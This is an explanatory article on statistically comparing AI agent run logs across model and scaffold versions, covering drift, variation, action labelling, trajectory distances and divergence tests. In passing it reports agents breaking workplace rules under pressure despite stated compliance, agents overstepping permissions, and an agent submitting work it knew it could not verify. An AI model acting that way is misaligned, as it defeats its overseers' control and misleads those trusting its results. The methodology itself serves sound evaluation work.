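# Comparing Populations of AI Agent Runs Across Versions and Over Time

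## What it means for an agent's behaviour to change

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, works through a task step by step. At each step the model writes an output that may contain a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a file, search the web or change a database record. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or steps. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex repair software this way. Other agents handle refunds, book travel or do research on the web.

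Developers often switch an agent to a newer model, rewrite its instructions or add tools, and users bring it new kinds of work. Any of these changes may alter how the agent does its tasks, and the people who depend on it will want to know whether, how and why its behaviour has changed. Comparing one record from before a change with one from after is seldom enough to tell, because even an unchanged agent behaves differently from run to run. The alternative is to compare many records from before with many from after, which requires some definitions.

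### Agents, versions and runs

The scaffold, which many sources call the harness, is the software around the model. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any task), the tools, the memory and the control loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together. A change in either can therefore alter the result. An agent version is one fixed combination of model, scaffold and settings, such as the temperature, a number that controls how random the model's choice of each word is.

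A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, recorded as a sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. Other names for it are trajectory and trace. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write a run of $K$ steps as a chain:

$$\tau = C_1 \oplus G_1 \oplus R_1 \oplus G_2 \oplus R_2 \oplus \dots \oplus G_K \oplus R_K$$

Here $C_1$ is the opening text with the instructions and the task, $G_k$ is what the model writes at step $k$, $R_k$ is what comes back from the tools, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces end to end. Each piece depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole run is therefore a product over its steps:

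$$P(\tau \mid t, v, E) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_v(G_k \mid H_k)\; p_E(R_k \mid H_k, G_k)$$

where $t$ is the task, $v$ the agent version, $E$ the environment (the files, websites, databases and machines on which the agent works) and $H_k$ the record up to step $k$. An agent rarely has only one task. If $w_t$ is the share of task $t$ in its work, the distribution over all its runs is $\sum_t w_t\,P(\tau \mid t, v, E)$. The shares $w_t$ are the task mix. All the runs that a version would produce on a stated task mix make up its run population, and the runs that somebody has recorded are a sample from it.

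Here, an agent's behaviour has changed when that distribution has changed. Behaviour means what *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls runtime behaviour, the observable actions that an agent takes during execution. A model's description of its own conduct is a poor substitute for observing those actions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 5,760 runs in which a manager or a deadline put pressure on them to break a workplace rule. Before the scenario began, all three models' stated compliance was close to the top of the scale, but their decisions under pressure differed significantly for some pairs of models.

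Drift is a change over time in the distribution of an agent's recorded behaviour, whatever its cause. Papers use the word differently. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for differences between repeated answers from an unchanged model. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), it means an agent overstepping its permissions during a single run. Kang and colleagues use "identity drift" only for a change that occurs after the model is replaced and exceeds the variation between repeats. Anyone comparing drift figures from different papers should check which of these each figure measures.

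### Why one run before and one after prove little

Within-version variation is the variation between runs of one unchanged agent version on the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with automatic tests that check each repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole set ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Although nothing changed between a combination's ten passes, its best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

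Runs still differed at temperature zero, a setting that should remove chance. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests produce small differences, which can grow if they occur early in a run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the same model in the same scaffold produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 94th, one run planned to search for a particular class in the code, while the other planned to check the source code. The first then searched a single file, inserted its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. If the model had been updated between these two runs, a reader could have wrongly attributed the difference to the update.

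Scores on a single task can vary even more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Averages over many tasks are much steadier. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its full test three times with two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points in the success rate. The two findings are compatible. If runs are independent, the standard deviation of a success rate over $n$ tasks is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 2.2 points for 500 tasks and 50 points for one.

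Agent runs can vary in other ways even when their success rate is steady. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. The mix of action types was fairly similar across repeats, but the order of the actions varied more. The amount of variation within a version therefore depends on the feature of behaviour, and anyone comparing versions needs to know that amount for the feature they are comparing.

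The environment adds variation that repeating runs on a single day will not reveal. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers kept the model, scaffold and tasks fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap on resources than under the strictest limits. The engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, but they did not measure this and only guessed that network traffic was the cause. Scoring also adds noise when another language model does the grading. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, regrading the same runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, about as large as those from repeating the runs.

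### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose two versions of a coding agent each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and each solves 60. The old version reads a file before editing it in 90 of its runs, and the new version does so in 40. The success rate is 60% for both, so it doesn't reflect this change. The two versions may also have solved different tasks. Their sets of 60 solved tasks could overlap by as few as 20, in which case the new version failed 40 tasks that the old one solved and solved 40 that the old one failed.

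Now suppose that a reviewer picks one run of each version at random and reads both.

| Old version's run | New version's run | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| reads first | edits without reading | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% |
| reads first | reads first | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% |
| edits without reading | edits without reading | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% |
| edits without reading | reads first | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% |

In 46% of cases the reviewer misses the change or sees its reverse. In the other 54% the reviewer sees the change, but only in one pair of runs. If the new version has a 40% chance of reading first on every task, two of its own runs on the same task will differ on this point 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so a difference within one pair is weak evidence that the versions differ. Alternatively, the new version may always read first on about 40 tasks and never on the rest. Telling these possibilities apart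 requires repeated runs of each task.

Real agents show the same pattern. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, ran the scaffold OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified with two different models. It solved 71.6% of the tasks with GLM-5 and 71.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, but the median run took 33 steps with GLM-5 and 17 with Opus. Failed actions made up 8.3% of the work with GLM-5 and 4.4% with Opus. Most of these figures come from one run per task, which is adequate for a median over 500 tasks but gives little information about any single task.

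Such a difference may not matter. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) gives some evidence that reading before editing helps, since agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68). But a stronger model may both read more and repair better, without the reading causing the better repairs. In the invented example, the new version read before editing less often, yet its success rate stayed the same. Its search tool may already display the relevant lines, making it unnecessary to open the file, or the tests may be too weak to catch careless edits.

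An agent's behaviour can change without getting worse. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* warns against enforcing a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. Even a lower score does not always mean worse behaviour. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Judging whether a change is good or bad requires a standard, such as cost, safety or obedience to the user's instructions, and comparing runs does not supply one.

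### Where a change can come from

Besides the tasks themselves, the formula for the run population has three inputs: the version, the environment and the task mix. In practice, these can be divided into smaller parts.

- The model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A provider can point an existing model name at an updated model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under one name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.
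- The serving system, meaning the hardware and software that run the model. Its rounding, grouping of requests and delays can all affect a run while the weights stay the same.
- The settings. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model's success rate hardly moved (63.5% at 0.2, 63.8% at 0).
- The system prompt, together with the rest of the scaffold's code, such as the rules for stopping or for shortening a long record.
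- The tools and the environment behind them. Companies migrate databases and revise data formats around a deployed agent, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Even test environments are hard to keep in working order: Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.
- The memory. Some agents store lessons from their own runs and reuse them. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, warn that such an agent can move away from what its owners intended, and it can do so without any new release.
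- The task mix. Gao and colleagues found that evaluating its own work took up 13.6% of one agent's labelled actions, more than for two others. That agent had been solving mathematics problems and the other two had been repairing software, and the authors allow that the tasks may account for part of the gap.
- The users, who decide what to ask for, how much to explain and when to interrupt. An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 tracks who is using the agent as well as what work they give it.

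A change in the task mix or the users can shift the distribution of recorded behaviour even when the agent version stays the same. Sources of change can also interact. Kang and colleagues gave three models the same persona and the same memory of past decisions. This raised compliance considerably in one model and made almost no difference in the other two, so the effect of the memory depends on the model.

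### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the distribution changed, what in it changed, and what caused the change are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Showing that the distribution changed requires statistical evidence that the versions differ by more than repeats of one version would. Describing what changed produces a behavioural diff, a statement of what one version does more or less often than another. The drop from 90 to 40 in the example is one line of such a diff. Establishing the cause, or attribution, requires a way to vary one component while keeping the others fixed.

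It can be clear that an agent's behaviour has changed without being clear why. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run on GPT-4o eight times in May and eight times in June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name. The measured effect averaged 1.18 on the paper's scale in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The samples are small, but it is hard to doubt that something changed. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but the evidence for this is weaker, because a change in the serving system could have produced the same results and the researchers could not inspect either the model or that system.

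Evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of work, each with its own limits. Controlled reruns give two versions the same tasks, so differences in tasks can't explain differences in behaviour, but they cover only the tasks someone chose. Automated searches compare two sets of runs for differences nobody specified beforehand, and can pick up differences that are due to chance. Public archives hold many runs collected by other people, often with several components changing at once. Audits that repeat one test over weeks or months can show when behaviour changed but not why. Session logs from deployed agents record real work, in which tasks and users change along with the software. Developers' incident reports are the most likely to identify a cause, because developers can inspect every component of their own systems, but developers also decide which incidents to publish.

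## Turning multi-step runs into comparable data

An agent's log is mostly text: the model's messages, commands, file contents and error reports. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) note in *Divergent Paths* that runs often last 10 to more than 100 turns and fill 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. To compare thousands of such logs, an analyst has to reduce each one to counts, a sequence or a set of coordinates. Every method loses some of the differences between runs, and no later statistical test can recover them.

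### One event stream and one set of action names

Scaffolds record the same work differently. One may write an entry for each tool call, while another writes one for each model turn, even when the turn includes several calls. The first step is to convert every log into a single event stream, an ordered list in which each entry holds the run, the agent version, the task, the step number, the action and the result. The table uses this form to show part of an invented run in which a coding agent has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates.

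| Step | Tool call in the log | Result | Shared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shell: `grep -rn parse_date src/` | three matching lines | search |
| 2 | `view_file src/dates.py` | text of the file | read |
| 3 | `str_replace` in `src/dates.py` | change saved | edit |
| 4 | shell: `pytest tests/` | one test fails | test |
| 5 | `str_replace` in `src/dates.py` | change saved | edit |
| 6 | shell: `pytest tests/` | all tests pass | test |
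| 7 | `submit` | run ends | submit |

The last column comes from the second step, which maps tool calls onto a shared set of actions. This mapping can't rely on tool names alone. The agent used its shell, a tool that runs any command, once to search and twice to test, so a mapping by tool name would count three "shell" actions and no tests. If a later scaffold had a separate testing tool, tests would appear to rise from 0% to 29% of actions even though the agent worked the same way. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) converts logged actions into a common form that preserves their effect on the environment. Opening `src/dates.py` in a file viewer and printing it with a shell command could then both count as reading.

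Comparing runs also requires a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. In one of their three benchmarks, Gill and colleagues counted each tool call as a step for two models, but counted all the calls in a turn as one step for the third. They say this resulted from the order in which they processed the data and wasn't a design choice. When they tried both methods on 48 tasks, they could predict success from a run about equally well. But run lengths and action counts would have changed a great deal, so comparing those across versions requires using the same rule for both.

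Analysts also have to decide whether to include the model's written reasoning. Gill and colleagues leave it out, and only one of the three models they studied exposed it. Gao and colleagues split each turn into what the agent observed, thought and did, and label the thoughts and actions. If an old version's log includes reasoning and the new version's doesn't, any measure that counts thoughts will show a change, even if both versions act identically.

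### Action frequencies

The simplest representation is a count of how often each action occurs. In the invented run, edits and tests each make up 29% of the actions, and searching, reading and submitting each make up 14%. Averaging these shares over many runs gives a behavioural profile in which every run has equal weight. Pooling all the actions before calculating shares gives longer runs more weight.

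Call the invented run A, and suppose a newer version of the agent produces run B on the same task: search, edit, test, read, edit, test, submit. In run B, the agent edits right after searching and reads the file only after the test fails. Action frequencies don't record order, so they are identical for A and B, which contain each action the same number of times.

Counts of tool calls also leave out purpose, since an agent may read a file to find a fault or to check a repair. Gao and colleagues propose a classification scheme, Act-ONOMY, to capture purpose. They built it from 565 sentences describing agents' behaviour in 20 research papers. Its ten groups are grounding, retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Grounding here means exchanging information with users, tools, other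 agents or the environment.

A language model applies the scheme. In each turn, it quotes the passages that indicate a behaviour and labels each one at all three levels. For ambiguous passages, it can use a library of cases that people have already decided. Two runs that Gao and colleagues examined closely received 33 labels over 10 turns and 53 labels over 16 turns, or about three a turn. If the agent wrote at step 3 of run A that the month is off by one and that it will correct this and rerun the tests, that step could receive labels for reasoning, planning and executing.

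Gao and colleagues profiled three agents, AG2, HyperAgent and SWE-agent, using 100 public runs of each. AG2 is a general framework in which several agents converse, and the other two are scaffolds for repairing software.

| Share of labels | AG2 | HyperAgent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 20.3% | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| Grounding | 18.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Reflecting | 0.8% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

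AG2 had different tasks from HyperAgent and SWE-agent. Those two did the same kind of work, but none of the 100 tasks in the HyperAgent sample is on the list of tasks that HyperAgent solved. Its profile therefore describes only failed runs, which give an agent more to reflect on.

To check whether the profiles are reproducible, Gao and colleagues drew separate sets of 25 runs 2,000 times and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the resulting profiles, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Two profiles of the same agent were typically 0.060 to 0.069 apart, depending on the agent, while profiles of different agents were 0.149 to 0.244 apart. With these tasks, 25 runs were enough to tell the agents apart almost every time.

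This is encouraging, but the three agents differ in both scaffold and tasks, and two versions of one agent will usually be much more alike. If an update shifted the true profile by only 0.03, samples of 25 runs would probably not reveal it, because chance alone produces distances about twice that size.

### Transitions and recurring sequences

Counting pairs of neighbouring actions recovers some of the order. Run A contains search→read, read→edit, edit→test (twice), test→edit and test→submit. Run B contains search→edit and test→read, which never occur in A. Dividing each count by the number of times the pair's first action occurs gives a transition probability. In run A, the agent tests after every edit and edits again after half of its tests.

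*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) uses transitions to compare ten coding agents from public archives. The agents combine GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models with four scaffolds, and the comparison uses shared action names such as `search_repo`, `read_file` and `run_test`. Each agent has a transition that sets it apart from the others. Moatless, a scaffold running a DeepSeek model, went straight from an edit to submission at 15.7 times the baseline rate. In SWE-agent with Claude 4, 60% of all transitions were from one file read to another.

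A pair says nothing about what happened two steps earlier. Oderinwale's software, ProcGrep, therefore builds longer units with byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to divide text into tokens. It works as follows:

1. Treat each action as a unit of its own.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in all the runs.
3. Merge that pair into a new unit wherever it occurs.
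4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

In run A the most frequent pair is edit→test, so the run becomes search, read, [edit, test], [edit, test], submit. Across a large collection, a later merge might join the two [edit, test] units into a longer one that stands for repeated attempts at repair. Merging only joins neighbours, so the [edit, test] unit would no longer match if the agent opened a file between an edit and its test.

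Oderinwale stopped at 192 units. At that size, grouping the runs by their units matched the true agent labels best, as measured by the V-measure:

$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Here $h$ is high when each group contains runs of only one agent, and $c$ is high when all the runs of one agent fall into the same group. The best value was 0.644 out of 1. The vocabulary was chosen partly using the agent labels, so it may separate these agents better than it would separate new ones.

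### How much of the fingerprint is scaffold

Using these features, a classifier identified the correct agent for 85.7% of unseen runs, compared with 11.1% by chance. Accuracy hardly changed on tasks absent from the training data, so the classifier had not simply memorised tasks. But the agents used different scaffolds, which are part of an agent version, so the accuracy may partly reflect those differences.

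The chance level of 11.1% corresponds to nine agents, and Oderinwale's main results cover nine, with 2,639 runs. Six used SWE-agent, and the other three each had their own scaffold and 300 runs. A classifier that identified scaffolds perfectly but couldn't distinguish between models would get those 900 runs right. By labelling every SWE-agent run as the same model, one with 300 runs, it would get another 300 right, or 1,200 of 2,639 (45%) in total. Scaffolds alone could therefore account for about half of the reported accuracy.

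If the classifier always recognised the three distinct scaffolds, it would have to name the right model in about 78% of SWE-agent runs to reach 85.7% accuracy overall, against 17% by chance. That would be good evidence that models have distinctive patterns of behaviour. But Oderinwale names GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as the most easily confused agents, with F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30. F1 combines missed runs and false identifications into one measure, in which 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy over nine agents could not reach 85.7% with two scores that low, so the F1 scores may come from a separate test.

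Even the differences among the SWE-agent models may not all come from the models. With the four older models, 85% to 97% of runs included a test within five steps of an edit. The figure was 18% with Claude 3.7 and 0% with Claude 4, yet Claude 4 solved 59% of its tasks, more than any other agent. Claude 4 probably tested at least some of its repairs, but either the mapping counted its test commands as something else or the public runs came from versions of SWE-agent with different tools. In either case, the classifier could be detecting differences in logging or tools, the same problem as with the shell in run A but on a larger scale.

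Oderinwale also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents' distributions. This is the square of the distance that Gao and colleagues use, so the two sets of figures are not on the same scale. The divergence was 0.518 between different generations of one model family and 0.533 between two scaffolds running the same model. The second figure appears to rest on a single pair, Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent and in Agentless. Agentless is an extreme case because it followed a set procedure and took 13 steps on average whether it succeeded or failed. A smaller change to a scaffold would presumably have a smaller effect.

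The closest pair, with a divergence of 0.250, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model distilled from Claude by training on its runs. Both agents' most distinctive transition was running a test straight after creating a file, which suggests that the Qwen model picked up procedural habits along with the ability to solve tasks. Both also ran in SWE-agent, and similar tools may have contributed, but they can't fully explain the similarity because other models in SWE-agent were further apart.

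### Position within the run

Some changes concern when an agent does something. The first edit comes at step 3 of 7 in run A and step 2 of 7 in run B. An analyst can record this as a step number or as a share of the run's length (43% and 29%). The choice matters if a new version only adds steps at the end, because the first edit then keeps its step number but comes earlier as a share of the run.

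Gao and colleagues studied 32 SWE-agent runs, half of them successful. Reflecting took up almost the same share of successful and failed runs overall (9.8% and 9.1%), but it took up 2.8% of the last three turns in successful runs and 9.5% in failed ones, a difference that a profile of whole runs would have missed. By reading the labels, the researchers also found that the agent sometimes recognised that it couldn't check its work and submitted anyway. This happened in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. The difference needs confirmation on new data, because there were so few runs and the researchers first noticed the pattern in a failed one.

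Positional features can also be rules. Oderinwale's software can check whether an agent searched or read at least twice before its first edit, or whether it made five edits in a row. With Claude 3.5, 11% of runs with five edits in a row succeeded, compared with 26% of the others. Each rule detects one pattern precisely and discards the rest of the run, so the analyst has to know beforehand which pattern to look for.

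### Distances between whole runs

An analyst can measure the distance between two sequences of actions instead of choosing features. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Turning run A into run B takes two operations, deleting "read" after the search and inserting it after the first test. Dividing two by the runs' length of seven steps gives 0.29.

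Fujikawa and colleagues use edit distance alongside three other distances. They compare runs on the same task and then average over tasks.

| Distance | What it compares | Runs A and B | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | shares of action types (Jensen-Shannon distance) | 0 | order |
| Global | whole sequences (normalised edit distance) | 0.29 | which mismatches matter |
| Local | sets of neighbouring pairs (Jaccard distance) | 0.57 | how often each pair occurs, and longer patterns |
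| Early | the first action | 0 | everything after it |

The Jaccard distance is the share of distinct pairs that appear in only one of the two runs. A and B contain seven distinct pairs between them and have three in common, so their distance is 4/7, or 0.57. None of the four distances accounts for results, so a passing test counts the same as a failing one.

All these measures require running both agents. The main contribution of Fujikawa and colleagues is a way to place an agent relative to others without running it on any task. They take a fixed collection of recorded reference runs and compute the probability each agent assigns to each recorded action, given everything before it. The agents don't have to act, because their models only assign probabilities to existing text. At step 2 of run A, for example, the old version might give "read" a probability of 0.9 and the new version 0.4.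 The natural logarithms are −0.11 and −0.92, so the versions differ by 0.81 at that step.

Let $\ell_{i,rt}$ be the logarithm of the probability that agent $i$ gives to the action at step $t$ of reference run $r$, and let $\bar{\ell}_i$ be its average over all $M$ steps. The agent's coordinates, and the distance between two agents, are

$$z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\left(\ell_{i,rt}-\bar{\ell}_i\right)_{r,t}, \qquad D_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

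Subtracting the average removes the agent's overall confidence and leaves the pattern of which actions it finds more or less natural.

The distance is meant to stand in for $K_{ij}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of runs that the two agents would really produce. For a single step, when two distributions are close, this divergence is about half the average squared difference in log-probability. Adding up over a run of average length $\bar{T}$ gives $K_{ij} \approx \frac{\bar{T}}{2}D_{ij}^2$. Fujikawa and colleagues prove a limit on the error of this approximation, before the extra error from having only a finite set of reference runs:

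$$\left|K_{ij}-\frac{\bar{T}}{2}D_{ij}^2\right| \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L_i\,\varepsilon^3}{3}+\lambda\,\varepsilon^2\,T_{\max}+\frac{\mu^2}{\bar{T}}\right)$$

The first term grows with $\varepsilon$, the largest difference in log-probability between the agents at any step. The second grows with $\lambda$, which measures how much the reference runs differ from the agents' own runs. The third comes from subtracting the averages, and $\mu$ is the mean difference between the agents in total log-probability over a run. $L_i$ is the average length of agent $i$'s own runs, and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length of a run. The limit is useful only when $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ are small, which means the agents already behave alike.

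To test the idea beyond that case, the researchers ran eight models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, and measured the divergence directly for all 28 pairs of models. The estimates ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as the direct measurements (a rank correlation of 0.95), but were typically 7.5 times too large. The map can therefore show which agents are most alike, but not how much they differ.

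They then placed 100 models on a map using 500 reference runs that two of the models had generated. A model's five nearest neighbours on the map also behaved similarly to it when run. By edit distance, they were 0.88 standard deviations closer to it than the remaining models were, compared with 0.40 for the five models nearest in size. The advantage faded by about the 30th neighbour.

The method is attractive for comparing versions because the same reference runs can be used for each new model, and successive versions of a model may be close enough for the approximation to work. Fujikawa and colleagues did not test this on successive releases, and the method can't detect changes in behaviour in situations that the reference runs never reach. It also needs the probability of a given text, which many commercial services do not return. The behavioural comparisons used one run per task, so they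 don't separate differences between models from variation between runs of the same version.

The map can also represent changes to a scaffold. Adding a component, such as a planning step, moves the agent from one point to another. In tests with 12 models on customer-service tasks, adding two components together moved the agent in roughly the same direction as the sum of their separate movements (median cosine 0.90, where 1 means the same direction). On ALFWorld the median was only 0.63, so the effects of scaffold changes do not always add up this closely.

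### Text embeddings and learned representations

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Computing one requires no list of actions. Gill and colleagues embed each action and each result separately as 3,072 numbers, so a run becomes a path through a 3,072-dimensional space. Run A's path has 14 points, two for each step. Because results have their own points, the failed test and the successful one are no longer the same event.

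Paths of different lengths are hard to compare, so they tried three ways of condensing them.

- Averaging all the points into one, which discards order.
- Grouping similar steps of the same task into numbered states and writing the run as a sequence of states. This keeps order but discards differences within a state.
- Training a small neural network, Precog-RM, to turn each path into 128 numbers so that successful runs of a task lie near one another and away from failed ones. For a new task, it needs a few runs with known outcomes. It averages the successes and the failures separately, and predicts the outcome of another run from the nearer average.

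They tested all three on customer service, function calling and simulated medical diagnosis, using three models. Each model made 50 attempts at each task, and the researchers kept only tasks with both successes and failures. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best of the simpler methods scored between 0.77 and 0.95 across the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Precog-RM had the highest score in seven of the nine.

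These results concern runs of the same task. The signal was much weaker in Oderinwale's data, which have one run per task for each agent. Predicting a run's success from the run with the most similar structure gave an F1 score of 0.35, against 0.13 to 0.24 at random. Much of the difference between runs comes from the task, and the link between behaviour and outcome is clearer when the task stays the same.

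Precog-RM makes little use of the order of steps. Adding each step's position lowered its score from 0.906 to 0.814 in one test, and then shuffling the steps made almost no difference (0.811). The written reasoning didn't help the simpler methods either, which scored 0.910 without it and 0.906 with it. This evidence comes from one model on one benchmark.

A representation trained to predict success will also tend to discard any change that doesn't affect the success rate, such as the coding agent in the earlier example reading files less often before editing. The plain embeddings would still contain that difference, but Precog-RM isn't trained to preserve it. This makes Precog-RM better suited to finding behaviour that separates good runs from bad ones than to describing everything a new version does differently.

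It will probably need retraining for a new kind of task, but perhaps not for a new model. When Gill and colleagues trained it on runs from two models and tested it on a third, its average score was 0.835, not far below the roughly 0.86 for models it had seen in training. On a benchmark it had not seen, it did no better than an untrained network.

Medical diagnosis gave the lowest scores because the models could often reach the diagnosis from what they already knew, so the recorded steps had little effect on the outcome. Removing the agent's ability to order tests caused no confirmed drop in success in 62% to 83% of the scenarios, depending on the model. This problem affects every representation in this section.

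### How reliable are labels from a language model?

Act-ONOMY depends on a language model reading each run correctly. To check this, Gao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the same 25 runs of each agent, and ranked the ten groups by how often each model used them. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. But Oderinwale reports near-zero agreement between language models from different families, and takes this as a reason to build vocabularies from the recorded actions instead.

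The two results concern different tasks. Oderinwale gave four older models a bug report, the correct repair and an agent's response. The models had to find the first step where the response departed from the correct repair, and decide whether the error lay in a name, in the choice or order of operations, or in how parts of the code depend on one another. This requires working out why a plan is wrong, which is much harder than deciding that a quoted command counts as executing.

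They also use different statistics. Oderinwale reports a Cohen's kappa below 0.05 between families. Kappa compares two judges case by case, and is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. A ranking compares totals, which can agree even when many individual labels differ, because errors cancel out and some groups are far more common than others.

Gao and colleagues also report kappas for individual passages, which make a fairer comparison. The three models together reached 0.76 for the ten groups, 0.71 for sub-actions and 0.65 for the finest categories. These figures cover only passages that all three models picked out, so they exclude disagreement about which passages to label. Two people labelling 90 passages reached 0.81 for the groups, but only 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for the finest categories. Agreement between models and people was about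 as low at the finest level. The ten groups look dependable enough for comparing profiles, but the 120 finest categories don't, because the models' fairly good agreement with one another on them may only reflect shared biases.

A language model is the wrong tool for questions with an exact answer. Oderinwale asked six language models to find runs that matched structural queries, such as one action following another, and their average F1 scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.28. ProcGrep scored 1.000 because its own matches served as the correct answers, so the test shows only how poorly the language models reproduced a search that ordinary code performs exactly.

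Labelling errors distort a comparison of versions most when they affect one version more than the other. The three models agreed better on the groups when labelling runs by GPT-4o (0.84) than runs by a Claude model (0.76), so reliability can depend on who produced the text. If a new version writes longer explanations, the labelling model may find more reasoning in its runs even if the tool calls are unchanged. Replacing the labelling model between two measurements could also create an apparent difference. The safest course is to label old and new runs with the same model and have people check a sample from each version.

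## Testing whether two sets of runs differ

After turning runs into counts, sequences or coordinates, an analyst can express the gap between the old version's runs and the new version's as a single number. That number is almost never zero, because even two sets of runs from the same version differ. A statistical test compares the gap with the gaps that chance alone produces. The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts as one independent observation. A single agent run can contain hundreds of steps, which are easy to mistake for independent observations.

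### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the gap between two behavioural profiles. Let $P_a$ and $Q_a$ be the shares of action $a$ in the old and new versions' runs, and let $M_a$ be the average of the two shares. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_a P_a\log_2\frac{P_a}{M_a}+\frac12\sum_a Q_a\log_2\frac{Q_a}{M_a}$$

The divergence is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If we toss a coin to choose a version and then pick a random action from its runs, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the action gives about which version it came from.

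| Action | Old version | New version | Average | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 50% | 35% | 42.5% | 0.010 |
| search | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| edit | 20% | 35% | 27.5% | 0.015 |
| test | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

In this invented example, reading fell by 15 percentage points and editing rose by 15. Editing contributes more to the total because it was initially less common. The total is about 0.025 bits, so a single action provides very little information about which version produced it. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this total, about 0.157. Some software uses natural logarithms, which give 0.017 and 0.130 for the same profiles, so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale.

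Neither number shows that the agent changed. If an analyst took two samples of $n$ independent actions from one unchanged version with four types of action, the divergence between them would average about $1.08/n$ bits. With 44 actions in each sample, the average is 0.025, the same as in the table. With 2,000 actions in each, the average is 0.0005, so a divergence of 0.025 would be strong evidence of a change.

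Even this calculation is too optimistic for agents because it treats actions as independent, whereas an agent that has just edited a file, for example, is likely to run a test next. A better baseline is the distance between two sets of real runs from the same version, which Gao and colleagues measured with their repeated samples of 25 runs.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare whole runs instead of action shares. It requires a kernel, which is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two runs are. If $X$ and $X'$ are random runs of the old version, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random runs of the new one, then

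$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

The test statistic is the average similarity between two old runs, plus the average similarity between two new runs, minus twice the average similarity between an old run and a new one. When the versions behave alike, an old run and a new run are as similar on average as two runs of the same version, so the result is zero.

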